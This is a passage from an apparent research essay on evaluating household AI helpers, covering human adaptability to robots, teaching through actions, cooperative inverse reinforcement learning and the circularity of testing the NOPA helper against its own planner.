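The player with the wine glass is a single example, but experiments with robots have measured how often people change their plans for a partner. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a person's willingness to do so with one number, the adaptability α. When the person and the robot are following different strategies, the person switches to the robot's with probability α and otherwise carries on. Leaving out some details of the model, the chance that someone is still insisting after n disagreements is

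(1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 0.25, the probability that a person is still insisting is 0.75 after one disagreement and about 0.24 after five. Alice behaves like a person with α = 0, who never stops insisting. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review, still cites the model as a guide to how people and robots adjust to each other.

To test it, Nikolaidis and colleagues asked people online to carry a table through a door with a robot called HERB. The participants clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The table could go through in two ways, and the analysis included only people who had first chosen the way that HERB didn't prefer. It had 69 participants in three groups:

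- One group worked with a HERB that estimated each person's α as they went along, and insisted only if the person seemed willing to switch. In this group, 57% ended up doing it HERB's way.
- Another group first swapped roles with HERB so that it could learn their preference. Only 26% of them switched.
- In the last group HERB never gave way. Everybody switched, because the table would not move otherwise.

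The stubborn HERB is the closest match to the random-goal helper. When people can't finish a task by insisting, they find another way, but the planner doesn't, so Alice spends the whole episode in the wine-glass loop.

People can get into loops too. In a pilot study with 30 participants, HERB estimated α from only the previous step, and in 23% of cases the person and HERB kept switching at the same time. Unlike Alice and Bob, who get stuck because neither gives way, these pairs got stuck because both did. The cause was HERB's short memory, so the main study used three steps instead.

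People also remember how a partner behaved. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table with HERB and then had to pass HERB in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway, while those who had given way split evenly. Several of the people who insisted said they expected HERB to give in because it had done so before. The results were similar when 43 people did the table task twice. Those who had insisted trusted HERB more after the first part, but only 13% of them switched in the second.

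This matters when comparing the planner with real players. Each of the 12 people who played Alice met all three helpers, whereas the planner starts every episode with no memory of Bob. Someone who has just spent an episode taking forks back out of the dishwasher may well treat the next helper differently, even if it is a good one. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes robots that make use of this kind of learning by failing on purpose, so that the person finds out what the robot can't do. The planner would learn only where the objects had ended up.

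People gave way at similar rates in an experiment with a real robot arm. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) had 51 people use a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. When the arm estimated how adaptable the person was, 12 of 16 people switched to the other bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the last of three trials. When the arm followed the person's lead, only 2 of 17 switched.

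A third arm always went for its own choice of bottle, regardless of the joystick input. It therefore got a perfect score, the best of any arm, but people trusted it less than the arm that adjusted to them.

Sometimes people adapt to a helper and the score hardly changes. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), people played 20 rounds of a simplified Overcooked with a trained program whose behaviour stayed fixed. The 23 people in the analysis gradually took over more of the deliveries, but the number of dishes barely changed. By contrast, 18 pairs of people improved steadily.

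McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the program could do most of the work alone, which would hide whatever the person was learning. They present the study as a demonstration of their software, and they recruited the two groups separately, so the comparison is loose. But it shows that a flat score can hide a change in who does what.

### Leaning on a helper and watching it

Unlike Alice, people give way to their helpers, but they also rely on them, check up on them and talk to them, and each of these can slow them down. Alice therefore can't be treated as just a slightly pessimistic version of a person.

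Relying on a helper is often sensible. Suppose checking whether Bob has put the forks out takes 10 steps, and overlooking a mistake adds 30 steps later. Then skipping the check saves steps on average as long as Bob gets the forks right more than two thirds of the time. Reliance becomes a problem when a person stops paying attention to a helper that is usually right and the helper then makes a mistake.

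*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) had participants search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others received boards with defects already marked, after a robot's staged inspection. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30.

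The two groups uncovered about the same area of the boards and took about the same time, so those working with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. This was a subtle form of social loafing, the psychologists' term for reduced effort in a team. The evidence is fairly weak, because the final sample had 42 people and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

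*Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* found a similar drawback in a different task. Participants sorted coloured cubes while a humanoid robot looked towards one side or the other. The robot's gaze was right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. When the sorting was hard and the gaze was wrong, the group with the more reliable robot made more errors. People had learned how far to trust the robot, and relied on its gaze most when they were unsure themselves.

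Alice never makes this mistake, because she doesn't take Bob's record into account. She counts a fork as being on the table only if she has seen it there, put it there herself, or currently happens to guess that it is there. When a helper that is right 95% of the time leaves out a fork, the omission hinders her no more than it would from a helper that is often wrong.

People don't always feel less responsible when they work with a machine. In an experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending. They rated their own responsibility at 47.81 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 40.81 when it was a human. This is evidence against the idea that people simply leave everything to the machine. But people who feel responsible may still not pay attention, and those who missed defects when working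 beside the robot also said they felt responsible.

People may also do too much. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a simulated spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Ten teams consisted entirely of participants. In twelve others, the third member was presented as an AI but was actually an expert experimenter. These teams passed through fewer rings, even though their third member knew the task better.

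The two participants in these teams also moved their controls more often around each ring. Qin and colleagues interpret this as the participants overcompensating for a teammate they thought was deficient. But the researchers ran the two kinds of team in separate phases, so something other than the belief about the AI may have contributed. On the easy version, which is presumably closer to setting a table, the gap was small and not statistically significant.

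Other studies found that a helper took up people's time. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), people took longer over a joint task with a robot that made small talk. They spent about as long working, and the extra time was idle. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a coloured tower from memory, alone or with a robot that brought them blocks. The robot's help made them slower, so its speedup would have been negative. Yet 67% preferred the version that helped without being asked, and 78% thought it was the most useful.

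People can also fail to use help that is available. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) followed 20 people through an assembly task with a missing piece. The participants showed signs of needing help 28% of the time, and two finished without the piece because they never asked for it. Watch-And-Help can't capture this, because Bob helps without waiting for a request and Alice has no way to make one.

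These costs don't always appear. In simulated search and rescue, *When robots reshape teams* found no difference in workload or in the number of victims found when a robot replaced a human teammate. Hardly any of these experiments took place in anything like a kitchen, so their numbers don't transfer to Watch-And-Help. They do show that a person's response to a helper can raise or lower the score. A bad helper scores better with people than with Alice when people give way to it, while inattention, checking and chatting can lower even a good helper's score. If both effects carry over to household tasks, helpers' scores should differ less with people than with Alice.

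### A stubborn partner as a stress test

One could argue that Alice's failure to adapt to Bob is useful. When a person works around Bob's mistakes, they don't show in the scores, but Alice runs into them repeatedly until the episode fails. On this view, a helper that does well with Alice should do at least as well with people, who are easier to work with.

The random-goal helper is a bad helper, and its poor results with Alice reflect that better than its success rate with human players, who raise that rate by working around it. A person who works around a bad helper once in an experiment may also lose patience after a month with it at home.

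Alice's stubbornness determines how heavily a mistake is penalized, and nobody chose that penalty carefully. Suppose a fast helper finishes at step 80 in 90% of episodes, for a cumulative reward of 0.68, and gets Alice's goal wrong in the other 10%. With Alice, each of those wrong episodes becomes an endless loop and earns −1, whereas with people who give way it finishes at step 180 and earns 0.28. The fast helper therefore averages 0.51 with Alice and 0.64 with people who give way. A slower helper that never gets the goal wrong and always finishes at step 110 earns 0.56, so it beats the fast helper only when the partner is Alice.

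| Helper | Average reward with Alice | Average reward with people who give way |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, with the wrong goal in 10% of episodes | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Slower, always with the right goal | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The helpers rank in opposite orders with the two partners. The ranking with Alice is the better guide to which helper understands people, and the ranking with the other partner to which one gets the table set sooner. Both are worth knowing, but a single average from trials with Alice mixes understanding with speed.

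Alice isn't a worst case either, so a good score with her doesn't guarantee a good score with people. She exposes a helper's mistakes about where objects belong, because those mistakes undo her work. But her score doesn't drop when a helper has traits that would lull people into not checking, or moves so unpredictably that people would keep stopping to watch it. People could easily do worse than Alice with a helper like that.

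Alice's stubbornness also causes a problem in training, because a helper that practises only with her can learn to keep out of her way but never meets a partner who does the same for it. *NestRL* (2026) trains Overcooked agents to adapt to partners who are also adapting. One agent then tends to take the initiative or probe, while the other waits and follows. Alice can't play either role, because both depend on expecting the partner to respond.

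An easy improvement would be to run every helper twice, once with the original Alice and once with an Alice who leaves contested objects until last. The difference between the two scores would roughly show how much a person's willingness to give way could hide a helper's weaknesses. This would take no extra participants, and the wine-glass loop would show up as a specific weakness of the helper instead of being lost in an average.

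## Acting to finish the task and acting to be understood

The player who left the contested wine glass until last got the table set, but gave Bob very little evidence that he had misunderstood. Someone who wanted him to understand might have put the glass on the table early, while he was looking, and then paused. That would be a teaching action, which is an action a person takes partly to show an observer what she wants.

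An action can be informative without being meant to teach. When Alice carries a wine glass to the table, anyone watching learns that she wants it there, but she would have done the same in an empty apartment. If she had two equally good errands and picked the glass because Bob was watching, she would be teaching, even though a video of the two cases would look the same. An explicit message, such as "wine glasses tonight", differs from both because it tells Bob what she wants without moving anything.

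Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, express the difference as an extra term in what the person tries to maximise. In simplified form, she values an action at

task value + κ × (rise in the observer's belief in her true goal),

where κ says how much she cares about being understood. Suppose that fetching the wine glass first makes her route four steps longer, and would raise Bob's belief in the right goal from 0.5 to 1. She fetches it first if 0.5κ is more than 4, so if Bob's full understanding is worth more than eight steps to her.

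### The planner never teaches

For the planner that plays Alice, κ is zero in both stages, because it has no model of Bob and plans only for the goal. If two orders of errands are equally short, nothing in its planning favors the one that would make the goal clear sooner.

Bob can still infer Alice's goal fairly well from the demonstrations because he sees them to the end, when everything is where Alice wants it. Puig and colleagues tested a goal model that received only the last observation of each recording. 79% of the predicates it predicted were correct, and it found 75% of the true ones. For the model that received the whole recording, these figures were 85% and 96%. Much of the goal can be inferred from the final state of the apartment, regardless of the order in which Alice did things.

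The order matters more in the online version of the task, where Bob has to infer the goal while helping. Researchers still use this version to test new helpers, as in *MindZero* (2026). Puig and colleagues list three things Bob may be unsure about in this version: which objects Alice needs, how many, and where they should go. A person could show which objects she needs by starting with the one that reveals most about her goal, and where they should go by putting one down early. The number is harder to show, because someone who wants three plates acts just like someone who wants two until she goes for the third.

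The people who played Alice in the original task had little reason to teach Bob. Puig and colleagues showed them the exact goal and told them to finish as fast as possible. Bob's estimate of the goal was fixed before the episode began, so nothing a player did during the 250 steps could change it. Those trials therefore don't show whether people would teach a household helper that could learn from them.

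### Why a person might depart from the efficient plan

In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person and infers the reward she is pursuing. These methods usually assume that she behaves as she would if nobody were learning from her. The theory of teaching a helper by acting starts from an objection to this assumption. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make coffee, because a good teacher would also show where the spare supplies are.

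"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" makes the robot a player in a game with the person instead of a passive observer. Both act and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The rules don't require her to teach the robot, but she has a reason to, because both earn more when the robot understands her.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. She first makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches her, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

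Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly better. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes herself but gains 4.1 on the ones the robot makes.

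By the same sums, she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Making one of each earns 51 in total, while making staples and getting staples earns 92(1 − θ), which falls below 51 once θ passes 41/92. The upper limit follows by symmetry. Acting alone, she would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

This example proves that the best behaviour for the person can differ from what she would do alone, but not that it always does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations, without human participants, in which a robot learned from a path across a grid and then moved about by itself. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after a path designed to teach it than after one designed only to collect the most reward.

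Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a faster way to solve such games and applied it to cooking in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and she and the robot can each prepare one ingredient or none per round. The robot starts with meat, which both dishes need. A person who isn't teaching might then prepare bread whichever dish she wants, so the robot couldn't tell which one it was.

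In the best joint solution, the simulated person prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. The pair made the right dish every time in these simulations when she taught the robot this way, and failed up to half the time when she didn't. With four recipes, they succeeded more than 90% of the time when she taught, even if she sometimes made errors. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise perfectly rational and about 40% if she wasn't.

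Waiting works as a signal only because the robot expects to be taught. In a similar kitchen in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), a person wants soup while the robot believes she wants salad. She acts the same way whether or not the robot expects to be taught, but only the robot that expects it corrects its belief in time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) extends this with an algorithm that computes the robot's side of such a solution in a certain class of these games. The person can then convey any goal to the resulting robot, whatever the robot believed at the start.

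All of these solutions assume that the person and the robot play matching strategies, as if they had agreed on them beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person to follow her strategy.

A robot faces the same choice when a person has to infer its goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which someone who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. The paper's experiments supported the prediction that the two can conflict.

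For example, suppose the wine glasses are in one cabinet and the water glasses are in the next one to the right. The predictable route to the wine glasses is a straight line, but its first few steps look much like the route to the water glasses. A legible route swings left early, which makes it longer but lets Bob tell sooner where it leads. Alice walks straight towards her target, so Bob has to work out which cabinet she is heading for.

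Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path. People understood the motion better within that limit, but beyond it they found the motion confusing and were significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

### What people do when someone is learning from them

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people change their actions for an observer. In one experiment, 59 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goal squares. One group only had to reach the right square. The researchers told the other group that a partner who didn't know the right square would see their moves, and that their bonus depended on how well the partner then did.

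Several routes to a square could be equally short, but some passed close to a wrong square first. For two of the three goals, the model predicted that a teacher would approach from a particular side. People who were showing took that side in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The model did not predict that people who were showing would also swerve more often on the way to the remaining goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to signal that they were heading straight for it.

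The other experiment had 58 participants and a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. The participants knew the rules, and those in the showing group had to convey them to a partner who would play on a different grid. The showing group wandered over several safe colours and went back and forth between them. On average they revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for participants who were just doing the task.

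They also earned as many points, since extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. In Watch-And-Help, every extra step reduces the score, so this kind of teaching would lower it unless Bob made up the time.

In a later experiment in *Communication in Action*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), teaching could lose a player points. Each step lost one point, and landing on a red tile lost 10. Green tiles let the player jump over the next square with a probability of 3/4 if they were "strong" and 1/4 if they were "weak". Of the 80 participants, 41 had to show a partner which kind the green tiles were, and 50 points depended on the partner's answer. These participants jumped more often than the others, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. A risky jump is a good signal that the tiles are strong because a sensible player would be unlikely to try it unless she expected it to work.

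Viewers were more likely to judge correctly after watching someone who was showing rather than just doing the task. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high in the coloured-tile task and about 2.3 times as high in the jumping task. Telling viewers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate helped much less. It raised the odds by a factor of 1.14 in the coloured-tile task and had no detectable effect in the jumping task.

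Whether the demonstrator was teaching therefore mattered far more than whether the viewer knew it. A standard learning algorithm also learned the tile rules better from demonstrators who were teaching, even though it assumed that nobody was.

### Two plates and a wine glass

For example, suppose Alice wants two plates and a wine glass on the table, and she brings one object at a time. Bob considers it equally likely that she wants the two plates with a wine glass or with a water glass.

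If all the trips are equally long and she isn't teaching, she may as well fetch the objects in random order. The glass then comes first, second or third with probability 1/3 each, so on average it comes second. If she is teaching, she fetches it first.

Now suppose Bob sees her bring a plate. If he assumes that she is only being efficient, he expects a plate first with probability 2/3 under either goal, so he learns nothing about the glass:

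P(wine | plate) = (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2

If he assumes she is teaching, the plate surprises him. Suppose he thinks a teacher begins with the glass 90% of the time and with a plate the other 10%. The plate is still equally surprising under both goals, so his belief stays at 1/2. If she begins with a wine glass, he knows the goal whether or not he assumes she is teaching, because only one of the goals includes a wine glass.

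| Order in which Alice fetches things | Belief in "wine glass" after one object | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass, plate, plate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plate, wine glass, plate | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plate, plate, wine glass | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The table is the same whether or not Bob knows that she is teaching. In both cases, teaching makes him certain one object earlier on average.

Learning the goal earlier doesn't necessarily save time. Suppose Alice and Bob each bring one object per round. Bob can start with a plate, which both possible goals need, so they finish in two rounds whatever Alice brings first.

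With two plates and two matching glasses, the order begins to matter. If Alice starts with a glass and Bob with a plate, Bob knows which glass to bring next, and they finish in two rounds. If both start with plates, Bob has to guess the glass in the second round, and half the time they need a third. An Alice who picks her first object at random starts with a plate half the time, so they need 2.25 rounds on average, compared with 2 if she teaches Bob by starting with a glass. The gain is modest because Bob can do something useful while he is still unsure.

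Bob's assumption about Alice starts to matter when she might not want a glass at all. Go back to the smaller table, and give Bob three equally likely goals: two plates with a wine glass, two plates with a water glass, or just two plates. Alice brings a plate first. If Bob assumes efficient action, his belief that she wants no glass is

1 / (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) = 3/7, or about 0.43.

If he assumes teaching, it is

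1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

The higher figure is reasonable when Alice is teaching, because she would probably have started with a glass if she wanted one. When she isn't teaching, she starts with a plate two thirds of the time even if she wants a glass, so Bob is wrong to almost rule out a glass. In the benchmark, he would soon discover his mistake, because an episode with only two plates in its goal ends when the second one reaches the table, and this one would continue. In a home, he would not get this signal.

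### Assuming the wrong kind of person

Milli and Dragan ask which of Bob's two possible mistakes is worse. They call a person literal if she acts only for the task, and pedagogic if she acts to teach a robot that takes her to be literal. A literal robot assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one. Writing U for the payoff that the two share, they prove that

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot)
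≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot)
≥ U(literal person, literal robot)
≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot).

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person, because she teaches in order to improve the result. And the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't help. A robot that treats a literal person's actions as teaching therefore never gets a better result, and may get a worse one, than a robot that takes a pedagogic person's actions literally.

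Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the human demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As the theory predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, which is the opposite of what the theory predicted. That difference was not significant.

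Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't do it consistently. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real people must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified.

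Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't fix this. Milli and Dragan explain how that can happen with a numerical example, which works just as well in Alice's apartment. Her goal is either to prepare a meal or to read with a snack, and Bob thinks the two are equally likely. Over nine episodes, this is what she fetches first:

| Goal | Coffee pot | Apple | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal (3 episodes) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
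| Reading (6 episodes) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In a model that matches these frequencies exactly, she starts with an apple a third of the time under either goal, so an apple leaves Bob's belief at 1/2. In another model, she starts with an apple in two thirds of reading episodes. This model predicts her actions less accurately, but after an apple it gives reading a probability of 2/3, and reading was the goal in two of the three apple episodes. The joint probability it gives to the true goals in all three is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.15, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model. Its error happens to offset Bob's mistaken belief that the two goals are equally common.

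This mostly supports using a scripted planner. A goal model trained on Alice's recordings is in effect a literal robot, because the recordings contain no teaching, and literal robots seem to be the safer choice. Making Alice more lifelike by having her teach could even make Bob a worse helper, if it led him to mistake ordinary actions, such as putting away the shopping, for teaching.

But a helper tuned to Alice would miss some of what a teacher conveys through her actions. In the example with three goals, it would learn little from the teacher not starting with a glass. It would also learn little from the cook who waits to show that she wants a sandwich, because Alice never waits for the helper's benefit, so it would have no examples to learn from.

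It could also misread a teacher badly. Imagine that a person who wants the wine glass picks up a water glass, shakes her head at Bob and puts it back. Another person would understand at once. A Bob tuned to Alice knows that she picks up a water glass first a third of the time when she wants one, and practically never when she wants a wine glass. If he allows a 1% chance of a stray grab, his belief in the water glass after she picks it up is

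(1/3) / (1/3 + 0.01), or about 0.97.

She has taught Bob the opposite of what she meant. Milli and Dragan's ranking does not apply here, because they assume that the person adjusts her teaching to the robot she has, and this person is teaching him as she would teach a friend.

People often use words or a look to show that an action is meant to teach something. *Communication in Action* discusses an experiment by Butler and Markman in which four-year-olds saw an adult put a block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The children explored the block's magnetism more if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had placed it there on purpose without addressing them. Bob could use similar cues to judge whether an action is meant to teach him something or only to finish the task. He can't learn to use them from Alice, because she never gives any.

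The hybrid helper had even less opportunity to learn this. Puig and colleagues always gave it Alice's true goal during training, so it never had to infer her goal from her actions. The benchmark also gives helpers no credit for being easy to teach, though Milli and Dragan suggest that making robots easy to teach may be a better aim than building robots that look for lessons. If Bob made his misunderstandings obvious so that a person could correct them, he would gain nothing from it when working with Alice.

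### People who don't teach, and people who talk

How much this matters depends on how often people would teach a household helper, and the experiments give little evidence about that. Ho and colleagues told participants to show something to a partner and paid them according to how well it might work. Someone busy cooking dinner may be less inclined to teach. Even among participants asked and paid to teach, the literal model better described 30%.

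Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot with real people and a robot. They found encouraging signs that people teach without being told to, but call the study very preliminary. Teaching is probably most common when a helper is new or has just made a mistake. A person who has lived with a helper for a year may expect it to know which glasses she likes. The planner would then be a reasonable stand-in for her on an ordinary evening, but not during the helper's first week.

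People can also just say what they want. Malik and colleagues rule this out in their cooking game by assuming that the person can't tell the robot which dish she has in mind. In the two-glasses example, saying "two plates and a wine glass" makes Bob certain before anyone has fetched anything, earlier than any teaching action could. It also settles how many plates she wants, which Bob can't infer from the order of her errands. Some later stand-ins do communicate. *GOMA* (2024), for example, adds requests and answers to the same kind of planner.

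Speech also has weaknesses. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative teaching game in which the teacher and the learner didn't always perceive the same things. These mismatches harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. "The glass next to the blue bowl" is little use to Bob if he is in another room and has never seen the bowl, but carrying the glass past him works whether or not he has seen it. Most people would probably do both, holding up the glass and saying "this kind".

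## When the helper's model of the person is the same planner

To infer a goal from actions, Bob needs some expectation of how a person with that goal would behave. When Alice brought a plate first, what he could learn depended on whether he expected her to be efficient or to teach. NOPA is the helper that Puig and colleagues introduced with the online version of the challenge. In it, Bob predicts what a person would do by running the same planner that controls Alice, his partner in the main tests.

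This makes the test circular, because Bob meets a partner whose behaviour his own model reproduces exactly. In symbols,

P_model(a | s, g) = P_partner(a | s, g),

where the left side is the probability that Bob's model gives to action *a* in state *s* under goal *g*, and the right side is the probability that his partner takes that action. With Alice, both sides are the same program, differing only in its random draws. With a person, the left side stays as it was and the right side changes. Tests beside the planner therefore show how well Bob helps when he is right about how his partner behaves, but not how much he loses when he is wrong.

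Such a test is still useful for finding other faults, since a helper that fails even with a perfect model of its partner must be failing for another reason. The circularity is a bigger problem when researchers compare helpers. One of NOPA's rivals takes the most likely goal straight from a neural network and never checks it against a prediction of Alice's actions. NOPA's exact model of Alice gives it an advantage over this rival, but it would lose that advantage in a real home.

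### Where the planner appears in NOPA

The planner does three things in the study:

- It produced the 6,000 training episodes, in which Alice works alone. The network that proposes goals learned from these.
- It runs inside Bob, where it predicts Alice's next 15 steps under each goal he is considering.
- It plays Alice in the 100 test episodes.

The planner's role in the training data probably matters least. The network takes only the apartment's first and current states as input, so it can't rely on the order of Alice's actions in between. Puig and colleagues chose this design so that a network trained on Alice acting alone would still work when Bob moved objects too.

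Bob's predictions of what Alice will do are unusually accurate because both characters can see the whole apartment, unlike in the original challenge. If Alice still had to guess where things were, Bob's copy of the planner could easily predict a different cupboard from the one she chose. A person in a real kitchen might also open two wrong cupboards before finding the plates.

### How Bob discards the right goal

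Bob starts with 20 candidate goals from the network and runs the planner once for each. Each time Alice acts, he discards the goals whose plans don't contain her action. The remaining goals make up his belief. If 9 out of 12 remaining goals include a fork on the kitchen table, he gives that predicate a probability of 0.75.

This works well with Alice. In one episode that Puig and colleagues describe, she starts walking towards the dishwasher, and by step 2 Bob has rejected the candidate goals that involve nearby apples and salmon. Her actual goal is to set the table for three. But a person who wanted an apple might also walk to the dishwasher first, perhaps to shut its door.

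Suppose a person is setting the table. Twelve of Bob's 20 candidates are versions of that goal, and the other 8 are versions of stocking the fridge. On her way to the plates, she makes a detour towards the coffee table to look at her phone. None of the 12 table plans include a walk to the coffee table, but 2 of the 8 fridge plans do, because there is a cupcake on it. Bob discards the other 18 candidates. His belief that she is setting the table drops from 0.6 to 0, and he is now certain that she is stocking the fridge.

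A more forgiving rule would reduce the weight of a surprising candidate instead of removing it. If Bob kept each one at a tenth of its weight, his belief in the table would be

(12 × 0.1) / (12 × 0.1 + 2 + 6 × 0.1) = 1.2 / 3.8, or about 0.32.

He would still lean the wrong way, but he would recover as soon as she picked up a plate.

A pause does less harm than this detour, which happens to match a plan for a goal she doesn't have. If the simulator records the pause as an action, that action probably appears in none of the plans, so Bob discards all 20 candidates and draws new ones. He loses the evidence he had gathered, but no wrong goal looks certain.

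Bob can discard the right goal when a person fetches things in a different order from the planner. He checks only whether her action appears somewhere in the predicted plan, so swapping two short errands makes no difference if both fit into 15 steps. But suppose the planner would spend 16 steps on the forks and then go to a far cabinet for the wine glasses. The predicted plan ends before it reaches the glasses, so if she starts with them, Bob discards the right goal even though every step she takes serves it. The same would happen if she fetched the glasses first as a teaching action, to make her goal clear to him.

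Small departures also add up. If each action has a 5% chance of falling outside the plan for the true goal, independently of the others, one correct candidate remains after 15 steps with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. If the chance is 20%, the probability drops to about 0.04.

### What limits the damage

Using 20 candidates helps because several may share the right goal but have different plans. The planner's search is partly random, so one run may begin with the forks and another with the glasses. If each plan for the right goal has a 10% chance of containing the person's action, at least one of 12 survives with probability 1 − 0.9¹², or about 0.72. With only three such plans, the probability is about 0.27. Bob may have few candidates with the right goal early in an episode, because the task definitions allow 661 different goals. Extra candidates don't help when the person looks at the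 phone, since no plan for setting the table includes that action.

Bob also draws new candidates when none are left or when 15 steps have passed. In the phone example, two wrong candidates remain, so he doesn't redraw at once. When the person turns back and heads for the plates, those two probably fail as well, and Bob draws 20 more, with plans that start from her current position. He may have carried an apple towards the fridge by then, but he has lost only a few steps, not the whole episode. NOPA can also return objects it didn't need to pick up.

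Even Alice doesn't always follow Bob's predictions. Her search may settle on a different order from the one Bob's copy of her planner finds, and his help may change what she needs to do next. NOPA therefore has to cope with some wrong predictions even in the circular test. But these errors come from planning, not from human distractions such as phones, and nobody chose the 20 candidates and 15 steps to handle such distractions.

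If a person surprised Bob at every step, he would redraw his candidates each time and rely on the network alone. Puig and colleagues tested a version of NOPA that didn't check its candidates against predicted actions, and it gave significantly less speedup, but they tested it only with the planner playing Alice. Their test with human players used the complete NOPA, the rival that relies on the network, and the random-goal helper, so how much the check helps with people is unknown.

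### What an exact model was worth in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues measured the value of an exact model more directly. They split their recordings of people playing Overcooked into two sets and trained an imitation program on each. One program served as the helper's model of a person, and the other played the person in the tests. Some helpers were instead given the program that played the person, so their model was exact, like Bob's in NOPA.

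A planning helper that expected its partner to follow the best joint plan did well with a copy of itself but much worse with the imitation program, partly because that program moved more slowly than the helper expected. Giving a planning helper the exact program it would meet as its model of the partner improved its score. But when the model came from the other half of the recordings, the pair often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

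This exaggerates how much an imperfect model usually hurts performance. To keep the planning computationally manageable, Carroll and colleagues made every program deterministic, so a program stuck in a loop had no random moves to get it out. They could also run these tests in only two of their five kitchens. On the other hand, the two imitation programs learned from the same kind of recordings, and Carroll and colleagues think they resemble each other more than either resembles a real person. Alice's planner did not learn from recordings of people.

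Helpers trained by reinforcement learning showed the same problem in a milder form. In a kitchen with two pots, some that had practised only with copies of themselves used just the top pot, and waited there for their human partner to deliver the soup while that partner filled the bottom one. A helper that had trained with an imitation program learned to use both pots.

Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one of three helpers. The helper trained with the imitation program did better than the two trained without human data in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). This analysis left out games in which people mostly watched the helper or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the helper trained with copies of itself just missed significance (p =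 0.06). The study did not test the planning helpers with people, so the paper shows the loops only in games between programs.

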